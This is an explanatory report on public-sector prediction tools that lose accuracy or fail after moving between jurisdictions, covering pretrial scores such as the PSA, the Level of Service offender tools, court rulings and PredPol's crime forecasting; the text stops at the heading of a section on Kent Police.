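# When public-sector algorithms fail after being moved between countries and jurisdictions

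## What moves between jurisdictions, and how failure is measured

In the late 2010s, judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score built on nationwide data, to help decide whom to release before trial. The PSA's stated rearrest rate for high-risk people who were released was 55%. In Cook County the rate was 24% between October 2017 and December 2018, according to Criminal Legal News.

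Cook County's use of the PSA is a transfer, meaning the use in one jurisdiction of an algorithm, model design or software system built for another. The home jurisdiction is the place whose data, laws and practice shaped the tool, and the receiving jurisdiction is the place that adopts it. Governments have transferred offender scores, crime-prediction software, child-protection models, benefits systems and medical AI. More recently they have adopted general-purpose models, which are AI models, usually large language models, trained on broad data that can do many tasks without being rebuilt. Some also use AI agents, which are general-purpose models that plan and take actions with software tools, such as looking up a record or filing a form.

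Money is a major reason algorithms move between jurisdictions. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who build, buy or manage predictive models for public bodies in five countries. They concluded that the richest and densest regions can afford risky experiments, while smaller and poorer ones depend on importing what others have already tried.

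### Three forms of transfer

In machine learning, "algorithm" can mean either the training procedure that learns a pattern from data or the model it produces, as Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) point out in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*. Either can move between jurisdictions without the other.

A county that adopts a finished model takes over its weights, the numbers that set how much each fact about a person counts. The PSA moved between jurisdictions in this form. Keeping the items, weights and thresholds unchanged is off-the-shelf use, while changing any of them with the county's own data is re-fitting.

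Sometimes a jurisdiction adopts only a system's design, which specifies the event to predict, the facts to use and the training procedure. It then fits that design to its own records. Much crime-mapping software works this way, with each police force supplying its own crime reports. The weights then suit the local data, but the decision about what to predict still comes from elsewhere.

Software built around one place's rules may make no predictions. The Australian state of Victoria bought an American product for HealthSMART, a programme that ran from 2003 to 2012 to give its hospitals a common electronic health record. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the product fitted local requirements less well than officials had thought, so developers had to rewrite most of the base system. The cost rose from A$240 million to A$566 million, and the government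 gave up. Failures of this kind show up as cost overruns, wrong payments or unusable screens, and the statistical measures below don't apply to them.

### What a risk score predicts

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded facts about a person or place, that represents the chance of a future event. Because designers need outcomes that an agency records, they train the model on something like convictions, even when officials care about offences. One modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that the ministry left race out of its reoffending model for this reason. Some groups might face a higher chance of conviction, and a model that included race would learn that pattern as if it were a pattern in offending.

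Recorded outcomes are a particular problem when a tool moves, because they depend on how local people and agencies behave. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wanted to forecast child maltreatment, which is hard to measure, so it used two substitutes: a further report to the county about the same child, and placement in foster care. As Levy and colleagues explain, the model therefore predicted what the community and the agency would do. Another county could copy the design exactly, but its residents might report different things and its courts might remove children on different grounds.

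### AUC, calibration and the base rate

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a car accident model that used 40 million records. Hardly any of those records involved a crash, so the model looked 100% accurate to senior managers, but only about one in five of its warnings came true.

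Researchers usually report two other measures. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted frequencies match actual ones. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it scores at 30% have the outcome. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving everyone's score would leave it unchanged, but a well-calibrated tool would then predict half the actual frequencies.

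The base rate is the share of a population to whom the predicted event happens, and it is easy to overlook in a transfer. A hypothetical tool flags 70% of true cases and clears 80% of everybody else. The base rate is 20% in its home jurisdiction and 10% in the receiving one.

| Per 1,000 people | Home (base rate 20%) | Receiving (base rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 140 | 70 |
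| Others flagged by mistake | 160 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 300 | 250 |
| True cases per 100 flagged | 47 | 28 |

The tool tells the two groups apart equally well in both places, with an AUC of 0.75 in each, counting a tie as half a win. But an official who learned at home that a flag means roughly even odds will now be wrong about 72 of every 100 people flagged. How much this matters depends on how the tool is used. An agency with 50 places on a voluntary programme can still offer them to the 50 highest scorers and do reasonably well, but an agency that detains everyone above a fixed threshold cannot ignore the change.

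There is a simple correction, and it works in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement (a 20% chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged person is a true case equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Here the strength of the evidence is 70% ÷ 20%, or 3.5, because a flag is three and a half times as common among true cases as among others. At home that gives 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.875, or 47%. In the receiving jurisdiction the base-rate odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9, about 0.111, and 3.5 × 0.111 gives 0.389, or 28%. Since the strength of the evidence is the same in both places, anyone can move a score across by swapping the base-rate odds:

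odds in the receiving place = odds at home × (receiving base-rate odds ÷ home base-rate odds)

A predicted 50% at home is odds of 1. Multiplying by 0.111 ÷ 0.25 gives 0.444, which is a probability of about 31%.

The correction assumes that the score was well calibrated in the original jurisdiction and that the receiving jurisdiction knows its own base rate. It also makes a stronger assumption, that true cases look the same in both places and so do people who are not true cases. If repeat offenders have long records in one county but mostly short ones in another, the formula gives the wrong answer.

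By the same arithmetic, the base rate alone could bring 55% down to 24% in Cook County only if the odds of rearrest there were about a quarter of those in the data behind the PSA. The gap for violence was larger. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analyzed court data from the same fifteen months and found that, among people whom judges released, 1% of those the PSA had flagged for violence faced a new violent charge, against 0.5% of those without the flag. The flag therefore had some ranking ability, since the people it picked out were charged at twice the rate of the others, but as a warning it was wrong 99 times in 100.

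These figures cover only people whom judges released. Judges released fewer than half of Cook County's high-risk defendants, and if they detained the most dangerous, those released would look safer than the label suggests. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes local studies of the PSA, also computes base rates from released people. In its study of Pierce County, Washington, the courts detained 36% of the people booked into jail, and people with higher scores were more likely to stay there. These base rates depend on judges' decisions as well as on crime, which is another reason to expect them to differ between counties.

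### How places differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes it as an open research problem that affects most predictive tools in government. The paper cites the example of Cook County, where the violent reoffending rate was a tenth of the rate in the PSA's nationwide data. The right repair depends on the kind of shift.

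The people being scored may differ between jurisdictions. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, introduced the PSA in 2017 for felony cases only, while other places typically also score people on lesser charges, according to the University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. If each recorded fact means the same thing there as elsewhere, the scores can still be right for each type of person, although the developers may have had data on fewer people of the type now common in the county's court.

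The base rate of the predicted outcome may differ between jurisdictions. In December 2019 a Massachusetts state commission advised against pretrial risk scores, partly because few defendants there miss their court dates. The commission conceded that such a tool could be attractive in a state where many do.

The link between the facts a model uses and the outcome it predicts may differ between jurisdictions. Suppose a tax office trains a fraud model in a country where every adult must file a return, so a missing return is suspicious. In a country where employers settle most workers' tax, a missing return is not a sign of fraud. The link can also change within one agency. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that after a tip-off, investigators began looking for human trafficking at car washes. There had been almost no trafficking reports before, so the model learned to predict trafficking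 wherever there was a car wash. Correcting the base rate or adding more of the old data would not fix either problem. Someone has to re-fit the model, and in the car-wash case the police also have to change how they collect cases.

A model fitted to one sample always picks up a few chance patterns in that sample, so it is somewhat less accurate on new cases, even from the same town. This loss is part of predictive shrinkage, the fall in a tool's accuracy outside the sample it was built on. A fair test of a transfer therefore compares the tool's accuracy in the new jurisdiction with its accuracy on new cases from the original one, rather than with the figure in the developer's first paper.

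The last difference lies in the staff, law and services around the tool, and no dataset contains it. A developer of crime-prediction maps told Veale and colleagues that the software spread to new precincts more easily than the working habits that made it useful. In some precincts, the job of checking the maps before they reached the patrol planner went to someone not quite qualified for it. The head of analytics at a European tax agency worried that a poorer European country was buying models pre-trained elsewhere from a large supplier, but seemed unwilling to pay for staff who could understand or change them. This is one official's worry about another country, and no one measured what happened next.

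The law can rule out a tool however accurate it is. Massachusetts has a separate statute on whether a defendant is a danger to the community, so the commission concluded that a bail score there could legally predict only missed court dates, not new crimes. A tool can also depend on local services. Police in Durham, England, built a score called HART to help custody officers decide whom to refer to Checkpoint, the force's own alternative to prosecution. A force without such a programme could import HART but would have no use for its scores.

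### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this last problem the "portability trap", in which designers fail to see that a solution made for one social setting may be wrong or harmful in another. They argue that programmers learn to prize code that works anywhere, and that machine learning encourages the habit by turning reoffending, loan default and bad hires into the same classification task.

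On this view, fairness is a property of the whole court, not of the score alone. A developer may guarantee that certain thresholds will keep racial disparity below a set level, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score only some of the time, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others. A careful designer must therefore build assumptions about local judges and institutions into the system, which makes it unsuitable for another court. Selbst and colleagues hold that even two court systems in the same field can differ enough to cause problems. They also doubt that statistical methods for adapting a model to new data are sufficient, because those methods treat context only as a change in the pattern of facts and outcomes.

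Their illustration comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators in West Africa. The engineers had considered different electrical sockets, but not how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity, and the equipment failed.

This is a conceptual argument, mostly about fairness, with no count of failed transfers. Taken strictly, it would condemn nearly every shared tool, which seems too strong. Entire states, including Kentucky and New Jersey, adopted the PSA, and researchers have tested it against local outcomes in places as different as Kentucky, California and Texas. The disagreement is about whether the differences that matter can be expressed as numbers. The correction above handles a lower base rate, but the Massachusetts statute can't be expressed as a number.

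### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct evidence is local validation, which means testing a tool against outcomes in the receiving jurisdiction. California requires it for pretrial tools under SB 36. According to the law's definition, quoted in Sonoma County's own study of the PSA (2023), a county must measure, among other things, how accurately and reliably the tool assesses the risk of a missed court date and of a new offence. Such tests often come late. Bernalillo County began using the PSA in June 2017, but the University of New Mexico did not complete a validation, on 10,289 cases, until 2021. A tool can also be tested on old records before it is used, as Los Angeles County did in 2014 with a child-protection score that it never used on a live case.

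Most transfers have no such study, and outsiders learn about them from interviews, audits, lawsuits and the press. The broadest collection, by Redden and colleagues, covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned by September 2020. They asked researchers and civil society groups for examples and ran keyword searches, because most governments keep no public register of such systems. They also chose countries partly by the languages they could read.

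A case had to attract attention to enter the list. Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after putting them into use, 17 had drawn critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. The list would miss a weak tool that nobody complained about, and every transfer that went well. Just over half the cases (32) concern policing and law, including 16 decisions to stop using facial recognition, and only one concerns health. The 61 cases can show how systems fail, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

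Redden and colleagues did not sort the cases by where each tool came from, but a rough count from their short summaries gives ten that involved a product from elsewhere. Four agencies used or tried such a product and then stopped: the Illinois child-protection department with a risk score, Kent Police with the American crime-prediction software PredPol, the German state of Baden-Württemberg with the burglary-prediction system PRECOBS, and Victoria with HealthSMART. Two more turned a product down before using it. Police in the Swiss canton of Solothurn decided against PRECOBS after watching it in two other places, and Toronto dropped its plan for ShotSpotter, an American network of gunshot microphones. The other four entries concern the American face-search company Clearview AI in Canada and New Zealand. The true number is probably higher, since the summaries do not give the origin of the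 models behind some commercial products, such as the benefit-checking software that four British councils abandoned.

Spokane, in Washington State, by contrast, dropped a locally built pretrial score for one developed elsewhere. It had commissioned the score from a nearby university and spent almost three years on it, delayed by staff turnover, software glitches and trouble connecting it to state court data. Officials then switched to the PSA, which needs less information.

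None of the ten summaries includes a measurement from the home jurisdiction, and without one it is hard to tell whether a tool failed because it was moved or was bad to begin with. Kent stopped using PredPol in 2018, and the Los Angeles police, who had helped develop it, also dropped it in April 2020, citing financial reasons.

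## Offender risk scores used outside their home jurisdictions, 1982–2020

Among public-sector algorithms moved between jurisdictions, offender risk scores are the best measured, because researchers have often tested the same tool in both its original and its new jurisdiction. Most of these tests report an AUC, and in most of them the tool ranks people less accurately after the move. Researchers still disagree about why, and those on each side have an interest in defending their own tools.

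### The Level of Service Inventory

The tool at the centre of the dispute began in Ottawa, where probation officers had to decide how closely to supervise each person. The psychologist Don Andrews wanted them all to consider the same facts before deciding. In *The Level of Supervisory Inventory (LSI)* (1982), Andrews describes cutting a 30-page interview schedule down to one sheet that fitted in an officer's casebook.

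The 1982 version had 58 items. An officer marked each one 1 if it applied and 0 if it didn't, and the score was the sum. Ten items covered criminal history, ten covered education and work, and nine covered alcohol and drugs. The rest dealt with money, family, housing, leisure, friends, emotional state, attitudes and probation conditions. The total indicated minimum, medium or maximum supervision. Every item counted the same, and Andrews found no evidence that giving some groups of items more weight would help much.

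Officers could override the score. When they noted special circumstances that raised or lowered a person's risk, reoffending rates differed in that direction from those expected from the score alone. Andrews left blank items on the sheet so that any office could try out a question of local interest, and he expected better instruments to replace the LSI in time.

The 1982 report's main sample was the first 598 people whom Ottawa's probation officers scored from the summer of 1980 onwards, of whom 83% were male and 55% were 20 or younger. *Never Going to Let You Down* (Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues, 2024) instead traces the tool to 112 white, male residents of halfway houses in Ontario and Manitoba. Halfway houses were involved later, when *Utilization of an Interview-Based Classification Instrument* (Bonta and Motiuk, 1985) tested the existing LSI on prisoners whom the authorities had placed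 in them. The figure of 112 may come from a follow-up of that kind.

### From Ontario to Singapore

Ontario's community corrections service adopted the LSI soon after the 1982 report. Andrews and James Bonta published the LSI-R, a revised version with 54 items, in 1995. The LS/CMI, a version with case-planning sections, followed in 2004. Multi-Health Systems (MHS), a commercial test publisher, bought the rights and sells the forms, software and training.

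*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in Australian Corrective Services* (Dancy, 2025) traces how the LSI-R and LS/CMI spread abroad. Probation services in the United Kingdom and the Channel Islands used the LSI-R widely from 1996 to 2000, and Jersey still uses it. Singapore's prisons have used the LS/CMI since 2011. In Australia, New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory use LSI-R scores in decisions about prison placement, treatment and parole. Several American states, including Colorado, Delaware and Hawaii, also bought the LSI-R.

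In 1999 Washington State's legislature ordered the corrections department to use a risk assessment to set levels of supervision. The department had little time and few alternatives, so it adopted the LSI-R. When researchers tested the tool on local cases, it did worse than the state had hoped, and the department built its own.

### How much accuracy the tools lost

The main figures for the Level of Service tools come from a 2014 meta-analysis by Mark Olver, Keira Stockdale and Stephen Wormith, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Hamilton and colleagues compared those figures with results for a newer product, the Ohio Risk Assessment System. Its developers built its community supervision tool from data on 678 Ohio probationers, and a University of Cincinnati institute licenses it to other states.

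| Tool and place of test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Level of Service, original sample | 0.77 |
| Level of Service, other Canadian samples | 0.69 |
| Level of Service, US samples | 0.61 |
| Level of Service, violent reoffending, Canada | 0.65 |
| Level of Service, violent reoffending, US | 0.56 |
| Ohio tool, Ohio | 0.70 |
| Ohio tool, Indiana | 0.59 |
| Ohio tool, Texas, with adapted items | 0.66 |

The tool's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5, was a little over half as large in the US as in Canada. For violent crime in the US, it predicted only slightly better than guessing.

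The Ohio results are more convincing because the tool's own developers co-wrote the studies that found the losses. Indiana renamed the tool but did not adapt it. Texas changed some items and added questions to suit a larger Hispanic population, and its losses were smaller. This is consistent with the idea that adaptation helps, but Texas and Indiana differ in many other ways, and nobody tested the unadapted version on the same Texans.

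### Why accuracy fell

A small first sample could explain part of the drop. If the 0.77 came from 112 people, 40% of whom reoffended, the margin of error would be about 0.09 either way, and the true figure could have been 0.69 all along. The developers also chose the items partly by trying out successive versions, which tends to make a tool look more accurate than it is on its first cases. But sample size can't explain the gap between Canada and the United States, because both of those figures pool many later samples. It also can't explain the drop of 0.11 in the AUC in Indiana, because the margin of error for the 678 Ohio probationers is about 0.04 by the same calculation.

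Olver's team attributed the American drop mostly to staff training and records. Training could well matter, because the score depends on an interview and on an officer's judgement of attitude and similar traits. Andrews noted in 1982 that trainees disagreed most about alcohol and drugs, attitudes, emotional state and probation conditions. In one check, officers scored 19 people before sentencing and again in prison months later. The scores had a respectable correlation of 0.80, but six of the 19 people would have moved to a different level of supervision. Andrews also warned that reliability could slip if officers lost enthusiasm or became too comfortable with the form. An agency that bought the forms but skimped on training would get less reliable scores.

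One argument is that Canada keeps criminal histories in one national database, while American agencies often look for reoffending in scattered local ones. Reoffenders whom those records miss are counted as not having reoffended. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that many crimes are never recorded, and that the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with local conditions such as police funding.

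Some arithmetic gives a sense of how far missing records could go. Suppose the tool's true AUC in the US is the Canadian 0.69, and the records miss some reoffenders at random. Those people end up among the apparent non-reoffenders. Whenever a known reoffender is paired with one of them, the tool is really comparing two reoffenders, and it puts the known one higher only half the time. So:

measured AUC = 0.69 − 0.19 × (share of apparent non-reoffenders who in fact reoffended)

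That share would have to be 42% to pull the figure down to 0.61. If half the people in the sample truly reoffend, the records would have to miss almost three-quarters of the reoffenders. If only 40% reoffend, even records that missed nearly all of them would not lower the figure that far. Random gaps can therefore explain a few points of the loss, but probably not most of it.

Gaps in the records could do more damage if they affect some offenders more than others. People who offend in several states are more likely to reoffend and harder to trace. Their earlier convictions may also be missing, in which case the officer leaves the criminal-history items blank and the score is too low.

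Hamilton's team thinks that focusing on training and records misses the main cause, which is differences between places in population, statutes, policing priorities and definitions of reoffending. Tennessee provides some evidence against the training explanation. Assessors there had to stay accurate to keep their jobs, but the AUC of Washington State's tool still fell by 0.07 to 0.10 before the team re-fitted it.

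Some LSI-R items look tied to one place. According to Dancy, the manual counts it against people if they "could make better use of time", and its examples of rewarding activities include stamp collecting, weekend barbecues and belonging to a church or service club. An officer in another country can follow the manual exactly and still learn less about the person from that item than an Ontario officer would.

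The largest pooled study supports Hamilton's team on the size of the variation, but less clearly on its cause. In *The Contours of Assessment*, Campagna, Hsieh and Campbell combined results for 130,515 adults in several countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia. They found that the accuracy of the Level of Service tools varied significantly between jurisdictions, and attributed this to legal, cultural and administrative differences. Their statistical methods can show that results differ by more than chance would produce, but can't separate the effect of law from that of staff training, since a jurisdiction usually differs from its neighbours in both.

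Another possible cause, which neither team stresses, is who gets scored. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (2025) describes Oregon's rule that people on probation first get a short screening score, and only those rated medium or high risk are then assessed with a fuller tool such as the LS/CMI. The screening removes the people who are easiest to tell apart from habitual offenders, so any test on those who remain will give a lower AUC than a test on everyone, even if the tool works just as well. AUCs from two agencies are comparable only if both agencies score the same mix of people.

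Both teams have an interest in the tools they discuss. Wormith, who co-wrote the 2014 meta-analysis, also co-wrote the LS/CMI. Hamilton's team helped develop the STRONG-R, a competing assessment that the company Vant4ge supplied to Tennessee under contract, and their paper names the company but declares no conflict of interest. Campagna has also co-written research on the STRONG-R. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and both teams accept that accuracy falls. But each team favours an explanation that supports its own product, since poor training calls for more training in the existing tool, and local differences call for a tool that its developers re-fit in every state.

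### The publisher's position

In *Implementing LS/CMI Across Global Contexts*, MHS acknowledges that predictions are strongest where the tools originated and describes US effects as "slightly smaller". This understates a fall from 0.69 to 0.61. The company's remedy is to adapt everything around the tool, including the training, the software and the local rules for using it, while leaving the items and scoring unchanged.

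Social work services in Scotland adopted the LS/CMI nationally between 2010 and 2012, with a shared computer system, formal quality checks and a process for reviewing requested changes. Quebec's carefully translated French version kept every item and the original scoring, and MHS reports acceptable predictive accuracy. For France, MHS cites a study of 128 offenders in which different assessors gave similar scores and the results agreed with related measures. Neither finding shows whether the scores predict reoffending in France.

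There is a reasonable case for this policy. If every agency edits the items, nobody can pool results or compare scores between places, and a small agency that re-fits a tool on a few hundred cases may make it worse. MHS also sells profile forms with US norms, which let an officer compare a person's total with those of American offenders. These norms change how an officer reads a score but not how the tool ranks people, so they can't raise a low AUC. MHS's approach is stricter than Andrews's in 1982, when the sheet included blank items for officers to experiment with.

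### Broward County and Kentucky

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a cleaner test of local differences, based on criminal-history data from Broward County, Florida, and the state of Kentucky. The researchers trained the same types of model on each dataset, using only the information that both contained, and then tested every model in both places. They defined reoffending as a new charge that led to a conviction. No interviewer had to judge anyone's attitude, so poor interviewer training could not affect the result.

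Models performed worse outside the jurisdiction where they were trained. In predicting any new offence within two years, a range of standard machine-learning models trained on Kentucky data scored 0.035 to 0.060 lower on Broward cases than models trained on Broward data. Models trained on Broward data scored 0.051 to 0.086 lower on Kentucky cases than models trained there, and some simpler models scored as much as 0.12 lower.

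The simplest models make the difference easy to see. The Broward one gives a point for being 31 or younger at the time of the charge, a point for at least four earlier misdemeanor charges, and a point for any charge in the past three years. The Kentucky one looks only at prior arrests, with a point for reaching two, another for reaching three and another for reaching five. Both turn the total into a probability with the same formula:

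probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 − score))

A total of 0, 1, 2 or 3 points means a 12%, 27%, 50% or 73% chance of reoffending. A 25-year-old whose only earlier arrest and charge came last year gets two points from the Broward model, a 50% chance, but none from the Kentucky model, a 12% chance.

Age accounts for much of the difference between Broward and Kentucky. The chance of reoffending peaked between 18 and 29 in Broward and in the early to middle thirties in Kentucky. Almost all the simple Broward models used age, while none of the Kentucky ones did. The reoffending rate also exceeded 50% at some ages in Broward but stayed below 40% at every age in Kentucky.

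The experiment covers only two places, and the Broward dataset is small. Its size probably explains some of the larger loss when Broward's models moved to Kentucky, but not the loss in the other direction, where a model trained on many more cases still performed worse than one trained on a few local ones. Differences in record-keeping could also still explain the results, since each place's outcomes came from its own files. Wang and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the underlying difference, including prosecution practice, social services, local culture and climate, but did not test them against each other.

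### A score built on national data

Developers can try to avoid the problem by building a tool on data from many places. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures used 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions to develop the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial score that mispredicted the rearrest rate in Cook County.

Kentucky, which replaced its own pretrial tool with the PSA in 2013, gives a fairly encouraging result. Wang and colleagues compared the PSA with models trained on Kentucky cases, in predicting any new offence within two years:

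| Model | Black defendants | White defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Simple Kentucky model (prior arrests only) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Larger Kentucky model | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The PSA, a national score, ranked people about as well as a simple local one. Only a model with many more inputs clearly beat it, and some of that advantage would come from the extra inputs rather than the local data. The PSA did less well on calibration. Among people with the highest raw scores, reoffending did not reliably rise with the score, though this may be due to chance because so few people scored that high. The test also covered two years, which is often longer than the pretrial period the PSA is meant to predict.

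*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) points out that another Kentucky validation relied on data supplied by the foundation itself. The paper also criticises the usual design of such studies, which treats each score as a single event and counts rearrests over the next year or two. But a person may be scored many times, and each decision can affect their job, income and family, and so their later risk.

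The University of New Mexico's second study of the PSA in Bernalillo County, published in 2024, covered 22,387 felony cases between July 2017 and June 2023. The PSA's AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, similar to those in the first study. The items based on age predicted little, as in Kentucky. Even among high-risk defendants, few committed a serious felony while awaiting trial. Most troubling, the flag for violent crime did no better than chance for Black defendants.

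The Bernalillo study also found that missed court dates rose sharply during and after the pandemic. The university's researchers thought the likely cause was a policy change that required extra status hearings, which gave defendants more chances to miss one. Court administration therefore affects missed court dates, and it differs between jurisdictions as much as policing does. This is a problem for *Man and machine*, which recommends placing more trust in studies of missed court dates because policing does not affect them.

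Across Cook County, Kentucky and Bernalillo County, the PSA's ability to put people in order held up better than the meaning of its labels.

### What the courts said

Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered the question of local testing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The state had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his score on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS's makers keep its full workings secret, and Loomis argued that using it violated his right to due process.

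The court disagreed, but it set conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must be able to explain the sentence on other grounds. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings. One is that the tool compares defendants with a national sample and that nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population. Another is that such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change.

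The court treated the missing local validation as a reason for caution, not a bar to use. The warning is of limited practical use, because a judge who reads it knows that the score may be wrong in Wisconsin but not in which direction or by how much. Correcting a score for a different base rate requires the local base rate, which a validation study would have produced.

Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), although the tools in that case had hardly moved between jurisdictions. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged the federal prison service's use of five psychological and risk tools on him, all developed at least partly by Canadian researchers. He argued that their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Level of Service tools were not among the five.

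The majority in Ewert v. Canada held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 but had not done the research to resolve them. The court held that the service had to investigate whether the tools it relied on were accurate for Indigenous people, but it did not find that they were inaccurate, and it rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. State v. Loomis let Wisconsin continue using a risk tool without such research, provided that judges saw a warning about its limitations. The rulings differ partly because the Canadian statute imposes a duty of accuracy on the prison service, while Loomis relied on a general right to a fair process.

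### Research and practice since the rulings

Researchers have since gathered much more evidence on the question in *Ewert*. *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025) pooled 45 studies of 86,409 people in several countries. It covered three families of tools, including the Level of Service scales and the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, a tool from Ewert's case. The typical correlation between score and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for others, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.66 in a group where half reoffend. The study found some evidence that Level of Service totals predicted less well for Indigenous people, and results varied a good deal by age, gender and region.

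This evidence makes it unlikely that the tools are useless for Indigenous prisoners as a group. It doesn't settle whether the tools are calibrated, because a correlation, like an AUC, reflects only the order of the scores. Calibration matters to prisoners because an overstated risk can keep them in higher security.

New Zealand has tested the LS/CMI on its own prisoners and probationers. MHS cites a 2026 study that followed 772 men for a year and found low-to-moderate accuracy, with no statistically significant difference between Māori and New Zealand Europeans. The LS/CMI added some predictive value to the static score the country already used. The lack of a significant difference is only partly reassuring, because a sample of 772 split into groups would miss a modest gap.

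In the United States, national guidelines from 2022, written with the Council of State Governments, advise agencies to revalidate their tools every five years with help from a university. Hamilton and colleagues say that agencies seldom do so, and that the companies and institutes supplying the tools resist changing items or weights. Oregon's Criminal Justice Commission did hire Abt Associates to study how accurately the LS/CMI predicted reoffending among people under supervision in the state, and the firm reported its results in *Oregon LS/CMI Assessment Final Report* (2019).

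Australia still uses the LSI-R on a large scale, and New South Wales alone produces tens of thousands of scores a year. Dancy considers the tool's value for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people unsettled and objects to items that raise the scores of people who are hostile to authority or say police have targeted them. Australian police enforced damaging government policies in Aboriginal communities for generations, so a mark on those items may reflect that history more than any inclination to offend. In 2025 Dancy called for a public investigation in all three jurisdictions to measure the tool's errors separately for Indigenous prisoners.

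## Crime-prediction software sold to other police forces, 2011–2026

PredPol, the best-known crime-prediction software, re-fitted itself every night to each force's own crime reports. Such software should therefore have adapted to new jurisdictions better than offender scores, which usually lost accuracy when moved. Several forces still stopped using PredPol, and few could say whether it had reduced crime.

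### How PredPol worked

PredPol came out of a collaboration between Californian academics and the Los Angeles police. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the method and its first trials, which began in Los Angeles in November 2011. Two of these researchers co-founded the company and three more sat on its board of advisers.

The method borrows from models of earthquakes, in which one tremor raises the chance of aftershocks for a while. The software divided a police district into boxes 150 metres square and estimated a daily crime rate for each:

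rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

The background rate is high if the box has had a lot of crime over the past year. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. If a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, the rate the day after a burglary is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.038, nearly double the background rate. A month later it is back to about 0.021.

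The software updated its estimates at four every morning, ranked the boxes and put the top 20 for each shift on a map. Officers patrolled those boxes when they had time. The software's only inputs were the type, place and time of each reported crime.

Some design choices stayed the same when the software moved to other forces. Mohler and colleagues picked a 150-metre box because it matched a city block in Foothill, a division of the Los Angeles police, and then used the same size in rural England. The map changed slowly. In the Southwest division, 97% of one day's boxes were still on the map the next day and 62% a month later, so an officer who knew the district would have recognised most of them.

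### Accuracy in Los Angeles and Kent

The researchers compared the software with police analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, in south-east England. The software and the analysts each chose 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift, and the researchers counted the crimes inside boxes that had not been given to any patrol. The table gives the share of the targeted crimes that fell inside each method's boxes.

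| Police division | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

The software predicted crime better than the analysts everywhere, so its forecasting still worked after the move. Its lead was smaller in Kent, probably because the analyst there was better. Kent's analyst spent three to four hours a day on forecasts and used police intelligence about prolific offenders. The Los Angeles analysts spent about half as long and mostly placed their prediction boxes where crimes had recently happened.

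The very large gap between the software and random boxes in Kent is less impressive than it looks because a random box in Maidstone usually lands where there is nobody to rob. Maidstone covers 393 square kilometres, much of it countryside, compared with 34 for Southwest. Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, warn that companies could exploit this by including a lot of empty land in a test area.

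These tests measured prediction. The trial of whether patrols based on the software reduced crime took place only in Los Angeles.

### Kent Police, 2012–2018

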